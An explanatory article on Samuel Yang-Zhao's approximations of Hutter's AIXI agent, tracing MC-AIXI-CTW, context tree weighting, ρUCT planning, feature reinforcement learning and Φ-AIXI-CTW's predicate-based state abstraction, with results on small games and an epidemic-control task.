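# Samuel Yang-Zhao's practical approximations of AIXI

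## What is AIXI, and how was it first turned into a working agent?

Samuel Yang-Zhao is a researcher at the Australian National University who builds practical approximations of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can do this. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) set out to improve on MC-AIXI-CTW, the closest approximation then available, which bases its predictions only on its most recent experience.

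### The ideal agent

The setting is a very general form of reinforcement learning. In each cycle, an agent sends an action $a$ to an environment, which returns an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. The observation and reward together make up a percept $x$. The agent can base its choices only on its history, the full record of its past actions, observations and rewards. It does not know what hidden states the environment has, and the next percept may depend on anything in the history, however old. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can.

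At time $t$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big(r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. The last sum runs over every program whose output agrees with the history so far and with one imagined future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. The bracket adds up the rewards in that imagined future, and $m$ is the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. To the left of the bracket, sums over percepts alternate with maximums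 over actions. AIXI averages over the percepts, which it does not control, and takes the best option at each of its own turns. This alternation is called expectimax, and the "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

The sum over programs has an equivalent form as a Bayesian mixture, a prediction that averages the models in a class, each weighted by its prior and by how well it has predicted so far. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the model class, the set of possible environments that an agent considers, and $w_\rho$ for the prior weight of an environment $\rho$. The mixture is then

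$$\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}} w_\rho\,\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

AIXI's class contains every computable environment. Its prior gives each environment $\rho$ the weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K(\rho)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\rho$, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes it.

There is a good reason to predict with a mixture. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, adapt a proof of Hutter's to show that, if $\mu$ is the true environment, then for any sequence of actions

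$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<k}\sim\mu}\sum_{x_k}\big(\mu(x_k\mid\cdot)-\xi(x_k\mid\cdot)\big)^2 \;\le\; \min_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}}\big\{-\ln w_\rho + D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\big\}$$

where the dot stands for the history and the current action. The left side is the mixture's total prediction error: the squared gap between the true probability of each percept and the mixture's, added up over $n$ cycles. The right side charges each model $\rho$ for two things. The term $-\ln w_\rho$, the logarithm of the inverse prior, is the price of having given $\rho$ little weight at the start. The term $D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $\rho$'s probabilities stand from the true ones. Since the bound holds for every model in the class, it holds for the cheapest.

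If the class contains the true environment, the divergence is zero and the total error stays under a fixed bound however long the agent runs. For AIXI the bound is $K(\mu)\ln 2$, so its total squared error in an environment of complexity 1,000 bits is at most about 693. If every model in the class is bad, the divergence keeps growing with $n$ and the guarantee can become worthless. The guarantee also covers only the actions the agent takes, not those it leaves untried.

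AIXI meets the requirement by putting everything computable into the class, which also makes it impossible to run. Evaluating the last sum means knowing which programs print the right percepts, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print anything more. A computer could approach AIXI's choice by running more programs for longer, but it could never tell when it had reached it. Veness and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour, as statisticians treat the minimax principle, and ask how to approximate its two computationally demanding parts, learning (the mixture over all programs) and planning (the expectimax search). They presented their approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2011. The paper's five authors included Hutter and Kee Siong Ng, who later worked with Yang-Zhao.

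### Learning from recent bits

MC-AIXI-CTW encodes its whole history in binary, so it predicts each percept one bit at a time. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, an action takes 4 bits, an observation 18 and a reward 3.

The models are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the bits before it. The root branches on the most recent bit, one way for a 1 and the other for a 0. The next node branches on the bit before that, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is a 1. Branches can differ in length, so a tree can use a long memory in situations that need it and a short one elsewhere. No branch goes deeper than a fixed limit $D$.

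The probability at a leaf comes from counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have turned up at the leaf so far, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator sets the probability of a 1 at

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

With no data this is one half. After a single zero it falls to a quarter, and after four zeros to a tenth.

The agent also does not know the shape of the tree. A tree of depth at most $D$ is either a single leaf or a split with any two trees of depth at most $D-1$ below it, so raising the maximum depth by one squares the number of shapes and adds one. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives the counts: 5 shapes for a maximum depth of two, 26 for three, 677 for four and 458,330 for five. MC-AIXI-CTW used depths of up to 96.

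Context tree weighting (CTW), which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all these shapes, and the work per bit grows only in proportion to $D$. The algorithm maintains one big tree with counts of zeros and ones at every node, inner nodes included. Each node $n$ then gets a weighted probability for the bits that have passed through it. At depth $D$ this is simply the KT probability. Everywhere else it is

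$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac12\,P_{kt}^{n} + \tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

The first half is for trees that stop at $n$ and pool all the bits that arrived there. The second half is for trees that split on the bit one step further back. The split divides the data between the child nodes $n0$ and $n1$, and their probabilities multiply. Expanding the recursion from the root gives a sum in which every tree shape appears exactly once, with a prior that halves at each node where the tree could either stop or split. At depth two, the tree with no split has prior 1/2 and the other four shapes have 1/8 each. This mild preference for small trees stands in for AIXI's preference for short programs. A new bit changes only the $D+1$ nodes on a single path, so the method takes little compute.

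Consider an example of the mixture with $D=1$ and the bits 01010101, preceded by a 1 that serves as the first context. There are two possible trees, each with prior 1/2. The unsplit tree pools all eight bits and assigns them successive probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2, 5/12, 1/2 and 7/16, whose product is 0.00107. The split tree sorts the bits by the bit before them. The four bits that follow a 1 are all zeros, and the four that follow a 0 are all ones, so each leaf contributes 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 = 0.273, and the product of the two leaves is 0.0748. Because the priors are equal, the split tree has 0.0748 / (0.0748 + 0.00107), or 98.6%, of the posterior. The next bit follows a 1, and the probability that it is a zero is 0.9 under the split tree, 0.5 under the unsplit tree and 0.894 under the mixture.

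An agent needs two changes to this scheme. First, the trees use actions as context but never predict them, since the agent chooses them. Second, each bit of the percept gets its own tree. The tree for the $i$-th bit reads the last $D$ bits of history plus the $i-1$ bits of the current percept that have already come in. Tic-tac-toe therefore needs 21 trees. Using separate trees keeps the counts for reward bits from mixing with the counts for observation bits.

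The convergence theorem applies to this agent if the environment is n-Markov, meaning that its next output depends only on the last $n$ steps and the current action, and if its rule never changes and $D$ is large enough. The agent's total squared error then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the error per cycle shrinks towards zero. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible one if, in addition, the agent can recover from any mistake, though they concede that this argument is not fully rigorous. The larger the percepts, the fewer cycles the context covers. In the Pacman game from their experiments, one cycle takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four moves.

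### Planning by sampling

Computing expectimax exactly is infeasible even when the model takes little compute. Pacman has 4 actions and $2^{16}$ possible observations, so a four-step search has up to $2^{72}$ possible paths, even ignoring rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead plans with ρUCT, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures from the agent's model. ρUCT generalises UCT, a Monte Carlo tree search method that had already worked well in computer Go.

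Each simulation starts from the present history and walks down a search tree in memory. Where it is the agent's turn, the planner picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $h$ is the current history in the simulation, $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward of earlier simulations that took action $a$ after $h$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards, and $T$ counts visits. The first term favours actions with high average reward, the second favours actions with few trials, and the constant $C$ sets the balance. On the environment's turn, the planner samples a percept bit by bit from the CTW mixture. When it reaches a history not yet in the search tree, it adds a node and plays random actions up to the horizon. It then updates the averages along the path with the total reward and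 starts another simulation. When time runs out, the agent has an estimate for each action it can take now.

ρUCT is a Bayesian planner because it updates the context trees as it simulates a future, just as the agent would learn if that future really happened. It then reverses the updates to restore the trees. With unlimited simulations, the average returns converge to the exact expectimax values for the model. During learning, the agent used only 500 simulations per move.

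In principle, such a planner needs no separate instruction to explore, because its plans already count any extra reward that trying something unfamiliar would bring later. AIXI can rely on this because it is a mathematical definition, so its horizon can be its whole remaining life. MC-AIXI-CTW plans over a short fixed horizon, between 2 and 12 steps in the experiments, and gives no value to a discovery that leads to reward only after that. Veness and colleagues therefore made it explore by having it act at random, with a probability that started at 0.9 or above and decayed slowly. With their settings for tic-tac-toe, the agent was still moving at random about 61% of the time after 500,000 cycles.

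### The experiments of 2011

The tests covered nine domains. The simplest is a maze of four cells in a row where every observation is the same, so the agent can locate itself only by remembering its moves. Two others are a larger maze containing a piece of cheese and a 4 × 4 grid, again without informative observations. In Tiger, the agent must choose between two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a penalty of 100). It can also listen, at a penalty of 1, for a hint that is right 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, listening works only while the agent is seated, and it must stand up before it can open a door. The other four domains are games: tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable one, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with three cards) against an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy, and a version of Pacman in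 which the player sees only its immediate surroundings.

The table shows what the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally on the eight smaller domains. The context and horizon are the settings from the learning phase. The last column shows the score when a simpler planner replaced ρUCT. This planner runs the same number of simulations per move but builds no search tree. Each simulation starts with a random action and continues with random play, and the planner takes the action with the best average total reward.

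| Domain | Context (bits) | Horizon (steps) | Experience (cycles) | Search time per cycle | Reward per cycle | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
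| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Two of the scores are easy to check. In Kuhn poker, the second player can average at most 1/18 per round against this opponent, which rounds to 0.06. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best reply to the random play is scissors, which earns nothing on average but loses to rock a third of the time. The opponent then repeats rock, and paper is certain to win. These certain wins make up a quarter of all rounds, so the best possible average is 0.25, which the agent achieved. The simpler planner got 0.20. It did about as well as ρUCT on most of the other domains, with Extended Tiger the clear exception. Veness and colleagues attribute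 the similar scores to their modest choice of problems, where an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents: U-Tree, which grows a decision tree over the history and splits a leaf when a statistical test finds different future rewards on the two sides, and Active-LZ, which bases its predictions on the Lempel–Ziv compression scheme. All three agents first learned while exploring and were then scored on 5,000 cycles without exploration. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both of the others in every available comparison. Active-LZ kept improving but learned much more slowly, and it has no result for tic-tac-toe because it would have had to enumerate every possible percept on each cycle. U-Tree did well on most domains, but its tests for new splits were so slow that 50,000 cycles took up to two days. The comparison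 with U-Tree deserves some caution because no public reference version existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own. For Active-LZ, they first checked that their code reproduced its inventors' results.

Pacman has about $10^{60}$ underlying states, and there were no scores from other agents and no known optimal score to compare the agent's results with. The agent's score rose with experience and with the number of simulations per move. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved indecisively in long empty corridors.

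Veness and colleagues name two main limits. The first is the model class. The agent will do badly if no tree of bounded depth predicts the environment well, and it will need a prohibitive amount of experience if only a very large tree does. They say it is unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. The second limit is the forced exploration, which was good enough for these domains but may fail on harder ones.

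Much of the later work on CTW changes what the algorithm averages over. Context tree switching, from Veness and colleagues, averages over sequences of trees, so that a small tree can predict early on and a larger one can take over once there is enough data. On the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of files for testing compression, it made some files 7% smaller than plain CTW did and none more than about 1% larger. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) applies the same kind of recursion to time. Its method averages over ways of cutting the data into segments, with a fresh model for each, so it suits sources that change abruptly. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Veness, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from prediction to control, in gambling problems whose odds shift. Adaptive CTW, which O'Neill, Hutter and colleagues published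 in 2012, handles change more simply, with a KT estimator whose old counts decay exponentially. In simulations by Veness and colleagues, partition tree weighting clearly beat that estimator when changes were few. *Skip Context Tree Switching* (Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie, 2014) lets a tree ignore up to $K$ stretches of the context, which helps when irrelevant bits lie between the useful ones. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that its work per symbol grows as $D^{2K+1}$, while CTW's grows as $D$. *Dynamic-Depth Context Tree Weighting* (Messias and Whiteson, 2017) drops the fixed depth. Its tree grows where a longer memory improves prediction and sheds branches that add little, under a fixed memory limit. On time series, it roughly matched the best alternatives with at least ten times less memory. All of these methods still predict from the raw sequence of past symbols. Veness and colleagues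 had also suggested, as future work on MC-AIXI-CTW, letting the nodes of a tree test arbitrary yes-or-no properties of the history, and Yang-Zhao took up that idea in his 2022 agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW.

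## How did Yang-Zhao replace recent bits with logical features?

A suffix tree can branch only on bits inside a fixed window of recent history. Yang-Zhao and colleagues use a small betting game, Jackpot, for which those bits are not enough. On each step the agent sees the same observation and either bets or passes. Passing earns nothing. The game has a hidden list of numbers. If the step number is a multiple of any number on the list, a bet earns 1 with probability 70%. On any other step, a bet loses 1 with probability 70%.

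If the list is 7, 11 and 13, the pattern of good and bad steps repeats only every 1,001 steps. An action takes one bit and a reward two, so a 96-bit window covers at most 32 steps, and it contains only the agent's own moves and their noisy results. The agent would have to guess from these where it is in the cycle. Three predicates (yes-or-no questions about the history, written in a formal logic) remove the need to guess. One tests whether the number of steps so far is a multiple of 7, and the other two do the same for 11 and 13. For a list with one number, one predicate is enough.

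Veness, Ng and colleagues suggested context trees that branch on predicates, which are as efficient as trees that branch on bits, but they left open which predicates to use. A designer can easily generate a thousand predicates, but these allow $2^{1000}$ combinations of answers. An agent that treats each combination as a separate situation will hardly ever meet the same one twice. To choose among predicates, Yang-Zhao turned to an earlier idea of Hutter's.

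### Choosing a map by code length

A state abstraction, written φ, is a function that maps each history to a state in a smaller set. In chess against an unchanging opponent, the current position is all the agent needs from the history. If φ is good, the states form a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and standard methods can then find the best actions. Designers usually chose φ by hand. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose it automatically. His framework, ΦMDP, gives each map a cost:

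$$\mathrm{Cost}(\varphi) = CL(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n}) + CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n}) + CL(\varphi)$$

$CL$ is a code length, the number of bits that an efficient code needs. The first term is the cost of the states given the actions, the second the cost of the rewards given the states and actions, and the third the cost of describing the map itself. The best map is the one with the lowest total. To code $n$ symbols from an alphabet of $m$ takes about

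$$nH + \tfrac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits, where $H$ is the entropy of the observed frequencies and the second part pays for writing those frequencies down. An MDP code sorts the history by state and action and codes each piece in this way.

Hutter included both the states and the rewards because using either alone leads to a useless extreme. If a map has only one state, coding the states takes no bits, but the map hides any pattern in the rewards. If a map gives every history its own state, past rewards are easy to code, but no state ever repeats, so the agent learns nothing it can reuse.

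His toy example shows the balance. Each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is the current observation plus twice the previous one. The candidate maps remember the last $k$ observations. By his formulas, the code length after 1,000 steps is 2,015 bits for $k=0$, 2,036 for $k=1$, 1,096 for $k=2$ and 1,279 for $k=3$. Two observations are enough to determine the reward, so remembering a third adds states that lengthen the code without improving prediction.

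There are too many maps to try them all, so Hutter suggests a random search. Each step splits a state in two or merges states. The search keeps the change if it lowers the cost, and occasionally keeps one that raises the cost so that it can escape a local minimum.

The first working agent came two years later, in Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter's *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2011). The agent used context trees that branch on whole actions and observations. It made 5,000 random moves, searched for the tree that gave this history the lowest cost, and then improved its behaviour with Q-learning, which adjusts one estimate of long-run reward on each step. With a single tree of 34 to 89 states, it did about as well as MC-AIXI-CTW on four domains from the MC-AIXI-CTW experiments (the 4 × 4 grid, Tiger, the cheese maze and Kuhn poker). It finished in minutes while MC-AIXI-CTW needed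 hours, largely because it did not simulate futures before every move. Nguyen and colleagues concede that MC-AIXI-CTW is the more principled method.

A random search may also miss the best tree, or even a good one. *Context Tree Maximizing* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) replaced the search with a close relative of CTW that directly computes the tree with the shortest code length. The new agent matched MC-AIXI-CTW on six domains, including Pacman, in an order of magnitude less time. On Pacman, however, the trees took so much memory that the agent discarded them at the start of every learning round and relearned from the latest round alone, according to a review by Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014), *Feature Reinforcement Learning*. The review also covers two later variants. One uses looping suffix trees, which can retain a fact over long stretches, and it solved a maze that ordinary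 context trees could not. The other scores maps by how well they predict long-run reward instead of by code length, and it beat MC-AIXI-CTW on Pacman.

### Why Yang-Zhao dropped the state term

Yang-Zhao and colleagues retained Hutter's cost but removed its first term, leaving only the rewards and the map:

$$\mathrm{Cost}^0(\varphi) = CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n}) + CL(\varphi)$$

Their reason is a counterexample. An environment has two observations and repeats the last one with probability 0.9. When the observation changes, the reward is 1 with probability 0.1. When it does not change, the reward is always 0. One map records whether the observation has just changed. The other puts every history into a single state. In the long run the costs, in bits per step, are these:

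| Map | States | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or unchanged | 0.47 | 0.047 | 0.517 |
| Single state | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The original cost is lowest for the single state, which gives no information about when a reward may come. If only rewards are counted, the informative map has the lower cost, 0.047 against 0.08. The problem gets worse as rewards get rarer, because failing to predict a rare reward adds few bits, while the states add bits on every step.

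The example concerns only prediction, since actions have no effect in this environment and no map could increase the agent's reward. Hutter himself had already warned that coding the states probably penalises large state spaces too much, and he derived a second cost function that averages over the possible state sequences and codes only the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues gave the states a weight of 0.1 and the rewards 0.9. Daswani and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the need to predict irrelevant features leads to maps much larger than necessary.

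With the term removed altogether, however, the reduced cost no longer measures how well a state predicts the next state. Take Jackpot with the single number 3 on its list. The predicate "the step count is a multiple of 3" shows whether to bet now, but after a "no", the next answer is "yes" only half the time. A map that tracks the remainder on division by 3 predicts both the rewards and its own next state, but only the original cost counts the second ability in its favor. This is harmless in Jackpot, because a bet has no later consequences. It could matter a great deal in a maze with a reward only at the exit. Every cell far from the exit predicts the same immediate reward, zero, so distinguishing those cells does not lower the reduced cost, even though a planner has to find its way through them.

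### From predicates to actions

Yang-Zhao and colleagues presented the resulting agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. It works in four stages.

The first stage generates predicates. The agent's language is a higher-order logic, in which functions can take other functions as inputs, so a designer can chain simple functions into complex ones. Some Jackpot predicates chain a function that counts the steps in a history with one that tests whether the count is a multiple of some number. For epidemic control, one type of predicate computes the infection rate in a group of people, finds which of 32 equal ranges it falls into, and tests one binary digit of that range's number. The first digit, for example, shows whether the rate is in the upper half of its possible values. The agent can also evaluate predicates using a background theory, a set of equations and rules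 expressing what it already knows. The designers generated 1,489 predicates for the epidemic and 1,000 for Jackpot. Some of the Jackpot predicates were deliberately useless, such as those that test whether a random bit equals 1.

The second stage cuts this set down. Any subset of the predicates defines a state abstraction, with the string of answers as the state. The selection method looks for subsets in which some state makes a given reward unusually likely. For each reward $r$ it compares

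$$\frac{p(r\mid s,a)}{p(r^c\mid s,a)} > D$$

where $r^c$ stands for all other rewards. The left side is the odds of $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Yang-Zhao and colleagues call a map sharp if every reward has at least one state and action whose odds reach the threshold $D$. They require $D$ to be higher than the reward's overall odds, which they compute by adding up its probability over all pairs of state and action.

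Basing the threshold on each reward's own odds helps keep predicates that predict rare rewards. In the counterexample above, a reward of 1 comes on only 1% of steps. A classifier that always predicts "no reward" is right 99% of the time, so ordinary feature selection gains little by keeping the predicate for a changed observation. But that predicate raises the odds of the reward to 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, compared with overall odds of 0.1/1.9, or 0.053, by the definition. It therefore passes a threshold of 0.1 but would fail one set at even odds.

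Comparing the odds with $D$ gives a yes-or-no rule for each reward, and the next step is to find predicates that the rule does not need. The method writes the rule as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one variable at a time until it reaches an answer. The paper's example is a function of three variables that equals 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 1. Its values for inputs 000 to 111 are 00000101. The full tree tests $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$. If $x_1$ is 0, the remaining values are 0000, so no further test is needed. If $x_1$ is 1, they are 0101. Testing $x_2$ would split these into identical halves, 01 and 01, so the reduction removes that test. The reduced diagram tests $x_1$ and, if it is 1, tests $x_3$. The paper proves that a reduced diagram contains no redundant predicate of this kind.

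The method, RF-BDD, runs this reduction on many small random subsets of the predicates, as a random forest does with decision trees. The agent keeps the predicates that survive in a large enough share of the subsets they appeared in. Using small subsets keeps the tables small, since a table of answers to 1,489 predicates would have $2^{1489}$ rows, and one for 8 predicates has 256. Yang-Zhao and colleagues instead justify the subsets by the order of testing, since a poor order can leave more predicates than necessary. That reason is weaker, because for a rule with a definite value in every state, the order changes only the size of the diagram. Any predicate that affects the rule appears in the diagram under every order.

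A drawback of small subsets is that they rarely put any two particular predicates together. The epidemic experiments used 500 subsets of 8. With 1,489 predicates, that many subsets would include each predicate fewer than three times on average, and any given pair would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in the same subset. The method will therefore probably miss a predicate that is useless alone but informative alongside another.

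The third stage, Φ-BCTW, learns to predict with the surviving predicates. It applies context tree weighting to a history in which the strings of answers replace the observations. As in MC-AIXI-CTW, each predicted bit has its own tree, but the tree for the first bit branches only on the previous state and the action. With 30 predicates and a 4-bit action, this tree is 34 levels deep. The result is again an exact Bayesian mixture that favours small trees. Nothing older than the previous state enters a prediction directly, so if an event from a thousand steps ago matters, a predicate has to encode it.

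Φ-BCTW predicts states as well as rewards because the planner needs both. Since every bit has its own trees, poor state predictions do not affect the weights of the trees that predict the reward. Yang-Zhao and colleagues also adapt the convergence theorem to show that the reward predictions quickly approach the true probabilities, provided the predicates can model the environment.

In the last stage, the agent plans with ρUCT, which now simulates sequences of states instead of raw percepts, so the agent only needs to evaluate its predicates on the real history. Because states recur, unlike full histories, the agent can keep its search tree and value estimates for its whole life and needs far fewer simulations per step.

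### The three approaches compared

| | MC-AIXI-CTW | ΦMDP with context trees | Φ-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a prediction can depend on | The last $D$ bits | Recent actions and observations, as far back as the chosen tree goes | Answers to selected predicates about the whole history, plus the current action |
| One model or many | Averages over all trees up to depth $D$ | Picks one tree | Picks one set of predicates, then averages over all trees built from them |
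| What a human supplies | A binary encoding and a depth | A class of maps and the weights in the cost | The functions and background theory behind the predicates |
| What theory guarantees | Error per cycle shrinks to zero in n-Markov environments with a fixed rule, if $D$ is large enough | With enough data, the cost identifies a good map, though a random search may not find it | Reward predictions converge if the selected predicates can model the environment, but selection may drop ones that matter |

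Φ-AIXI-CTW has an advantage because a single node can test a predicate that can condense thousands of steps into one bit. The advantage does not come from having more models, since the 96-bit contexts of MC-AIXI-CTW allow far more tree shapes than the 34 bits in the example above.

Much of that gain comes from knowledge that people supply. In the epidemic task, the designers assumed that the agent knows the contact network, at least approximately, and the form of the equations for disease spread and test results, but not the numbers in them. MC-AIXI-CTW gets no such help. Yang-Zhao and colleagues present the use of prior knowledge as a strength because domain experts can add what they know directly, and for practical use they have a good case. But AIXI needs no such knowledge, so relying on it moves the agent some way from the original idea.

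### How broad is the model class?

Kee Siong Ng, Yang-Zhao's supervisor and co-author, wrote in a post about their paper that they had extended the class of models to "essentially all (efficiently) computable functions". He added that this leaves a "highly non-trivial" selection problem, which they solve heuristically.

The claim is reasonable as a statement about the language. The logic is built on the λ-calculus, a universal model of computation, and can express practically any yes-or-no feature that a computer can evaluate quickly. But AIXI's guarantee depends on what is in the mixture, and the running agent's mixture covers much less than the language can express. In the epidemic experiments, RF-BDD retained between 23 and 34 of the 1,489 predicates, and the agent averaged only over trees built from those. If the right predicate was never generated, or was voted out, no tree in the mixture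 could use it. The paper itself claims only that the agent is the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time.

The two kinds of choice also differ in whether the agent can correct a mistake. A tree that predicts badly at first loses weight in the mixture but can regain it as evidence comes in. A discarded predicate has no weight for later evidence to raise, however strong that evidence is. DynamicHedgeAIXI, the agent in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), can add new models while it runs.

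## How well do the agents perform, and what happens when knowledge is added?

Yang-Zhao and colleagues began with four small domains: Jackpot, rock-paper-scissors, Taxi and Stop Heist. The rock-paper-scissors game comes from the 2011 experiments, and its opponent repeats rock after winning with it. In Taxi, the agent must pick up a passenger on a grid and drive to a destination. The researchers shrank the usual 5 × 5 grid to 2 × 5, removed the inner walls and set the reward for a delivery at 100, partly to shorten the plans an agent needs. In Stop Heist, the agent guards a bank and sees only whether a known suspect has turned up. Each visit makes more visits likely for a while, and frequent visits make a heist more likely. The agent receives a reward of 100 for stopping a heist, a penalty of 100 for missing one and a penalty of 1 for a false alarm.

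The baselines were U-Tree, which Veness and colleagues had also used, and PARSS-DT, a similar method that splits a leaf when the estimated values on the two sides differ enough. Both could split on any of the predicates that Φ-AIXI-CTW started with. Φ-AIXI-CTW matched or beat them on every domain. Both baselines did well on Stop Heist, but neither did well on Jackpot or Taxi. U-Tree also did well on rock-paper-scissors, where PARSS-DT improved slowly.

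The two domains where the rivals succeeded are easy. In rock-paper-scissors, a single predicate captures the opponent's habit. In Stop Heist, the payoffs make stopping the suspect worthwhile whenever the chance of a heist is above 1 in 201, so a rough estimate is enough. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suggest that Jackpot and Taxi need more predicates, and that both rivals also make spurious splits, which leave them with too many states to learn about.

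### Controlling an epidemic

The harder test is an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 contacts, which comes from an email dataset. Each person is susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious or recovered, and recovered people can become susceptible again. A susceptible person with $k$ infectious contacts catches the disease on a given step with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-\beta)^k}{\omega}$$

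where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\omega$ is the person's immunity. Immunity starts at 1 and can rise twice, once with each vaccination. A weak vaccine raises it to 2 and then 4, and a strong one to 10 and then 20. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the value in the 2023 paper, a person with three infectious contacts has a 49% chance of infection. One weak dose cuts this to 24%, and one strong dose to 5%.

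On each step the agent receives a positive, negative or unknown test result for every person. With the 2023 settings, an infectious person shows up as positive 72% of the time and an exposed person only 9% of the time, so the agent misses most of the people who are about to become infectious. It also starts with the form of the disease model and approximate information about who is in contact with whom.

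The agent has 11 actions. It can do nothing, vaccinate one fifth of the population, or quarantine the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% for one step. People are ranked by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. Quarantine lowers the agent's reward by 1 per person and vaccination by 0.5, so quarantining everyone lowers it by 1,133 per step and vaccinating a fifth lowers it by about 113. Each positive test lowers it by a further 1 or 10, depending on the experiment. Ending the epidemic adds 2 per person, or 2,266 in total. If the disease is still spreading after 1,000 steps, the episode stops.

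Most of the 1,489 predicates describe the agent's own past actions. RF-BDD, the agent's selection method, was much more likely to keep the ones about infections:

| What the predicate describes | Generated | Kept by RF-BDD (four experiments) | Kept by random forest (two experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate in a group | 55 | 3–10 | 10–16 |
| Change in a group's infection rate | 80 | 4–9 | 0 |
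| Share of recent steps spent on an action | 693 | 9–17 | 6–12 |
| Exact sequence of recent actions | 633 | 2–5 | 0 |
| Trend in the reward | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Infection rate estimated by particle filter | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,489 | 23–34 | 30 |

A particle filter tracks a hidden state with a set of simulated guesses. Here it had 100 guesses for the condition of 1,133 people, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues think the guesses collapsed onto a few poor ones. Only the particle-filter predicates used the disease model, and RF-BDD kept none of them, so that part of the agent's prior knowledge did not affect its actions. The contact network did affect them, because it determined the groups whose infection rates the agent watched.

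The agent's behaviour changed with the costs and the vaccine:

| Cost of a positive test | Vaccine | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Weak | Quarantines almost constantly and ends the epidemic quickly |
| 10 | Strong | Vaccinates almost constantly, with a few well-timed quarantines, and ends the epidemic somewhat later but with a higher average reward |
| 1 | Weak | Quarantines and vaccinates about equally often, with no clear pattern, but does better than random |
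| 1 | Strong | Does nothing most of the time |

These are sensible responses, especially when infections are heavily penalised. U-Tree and PARSS-DT did not improve on this task, but Yang-Zhao and colleagues report that comparison only for the setting where infections are penalised less, in which their own agent's behaviour was least clear.

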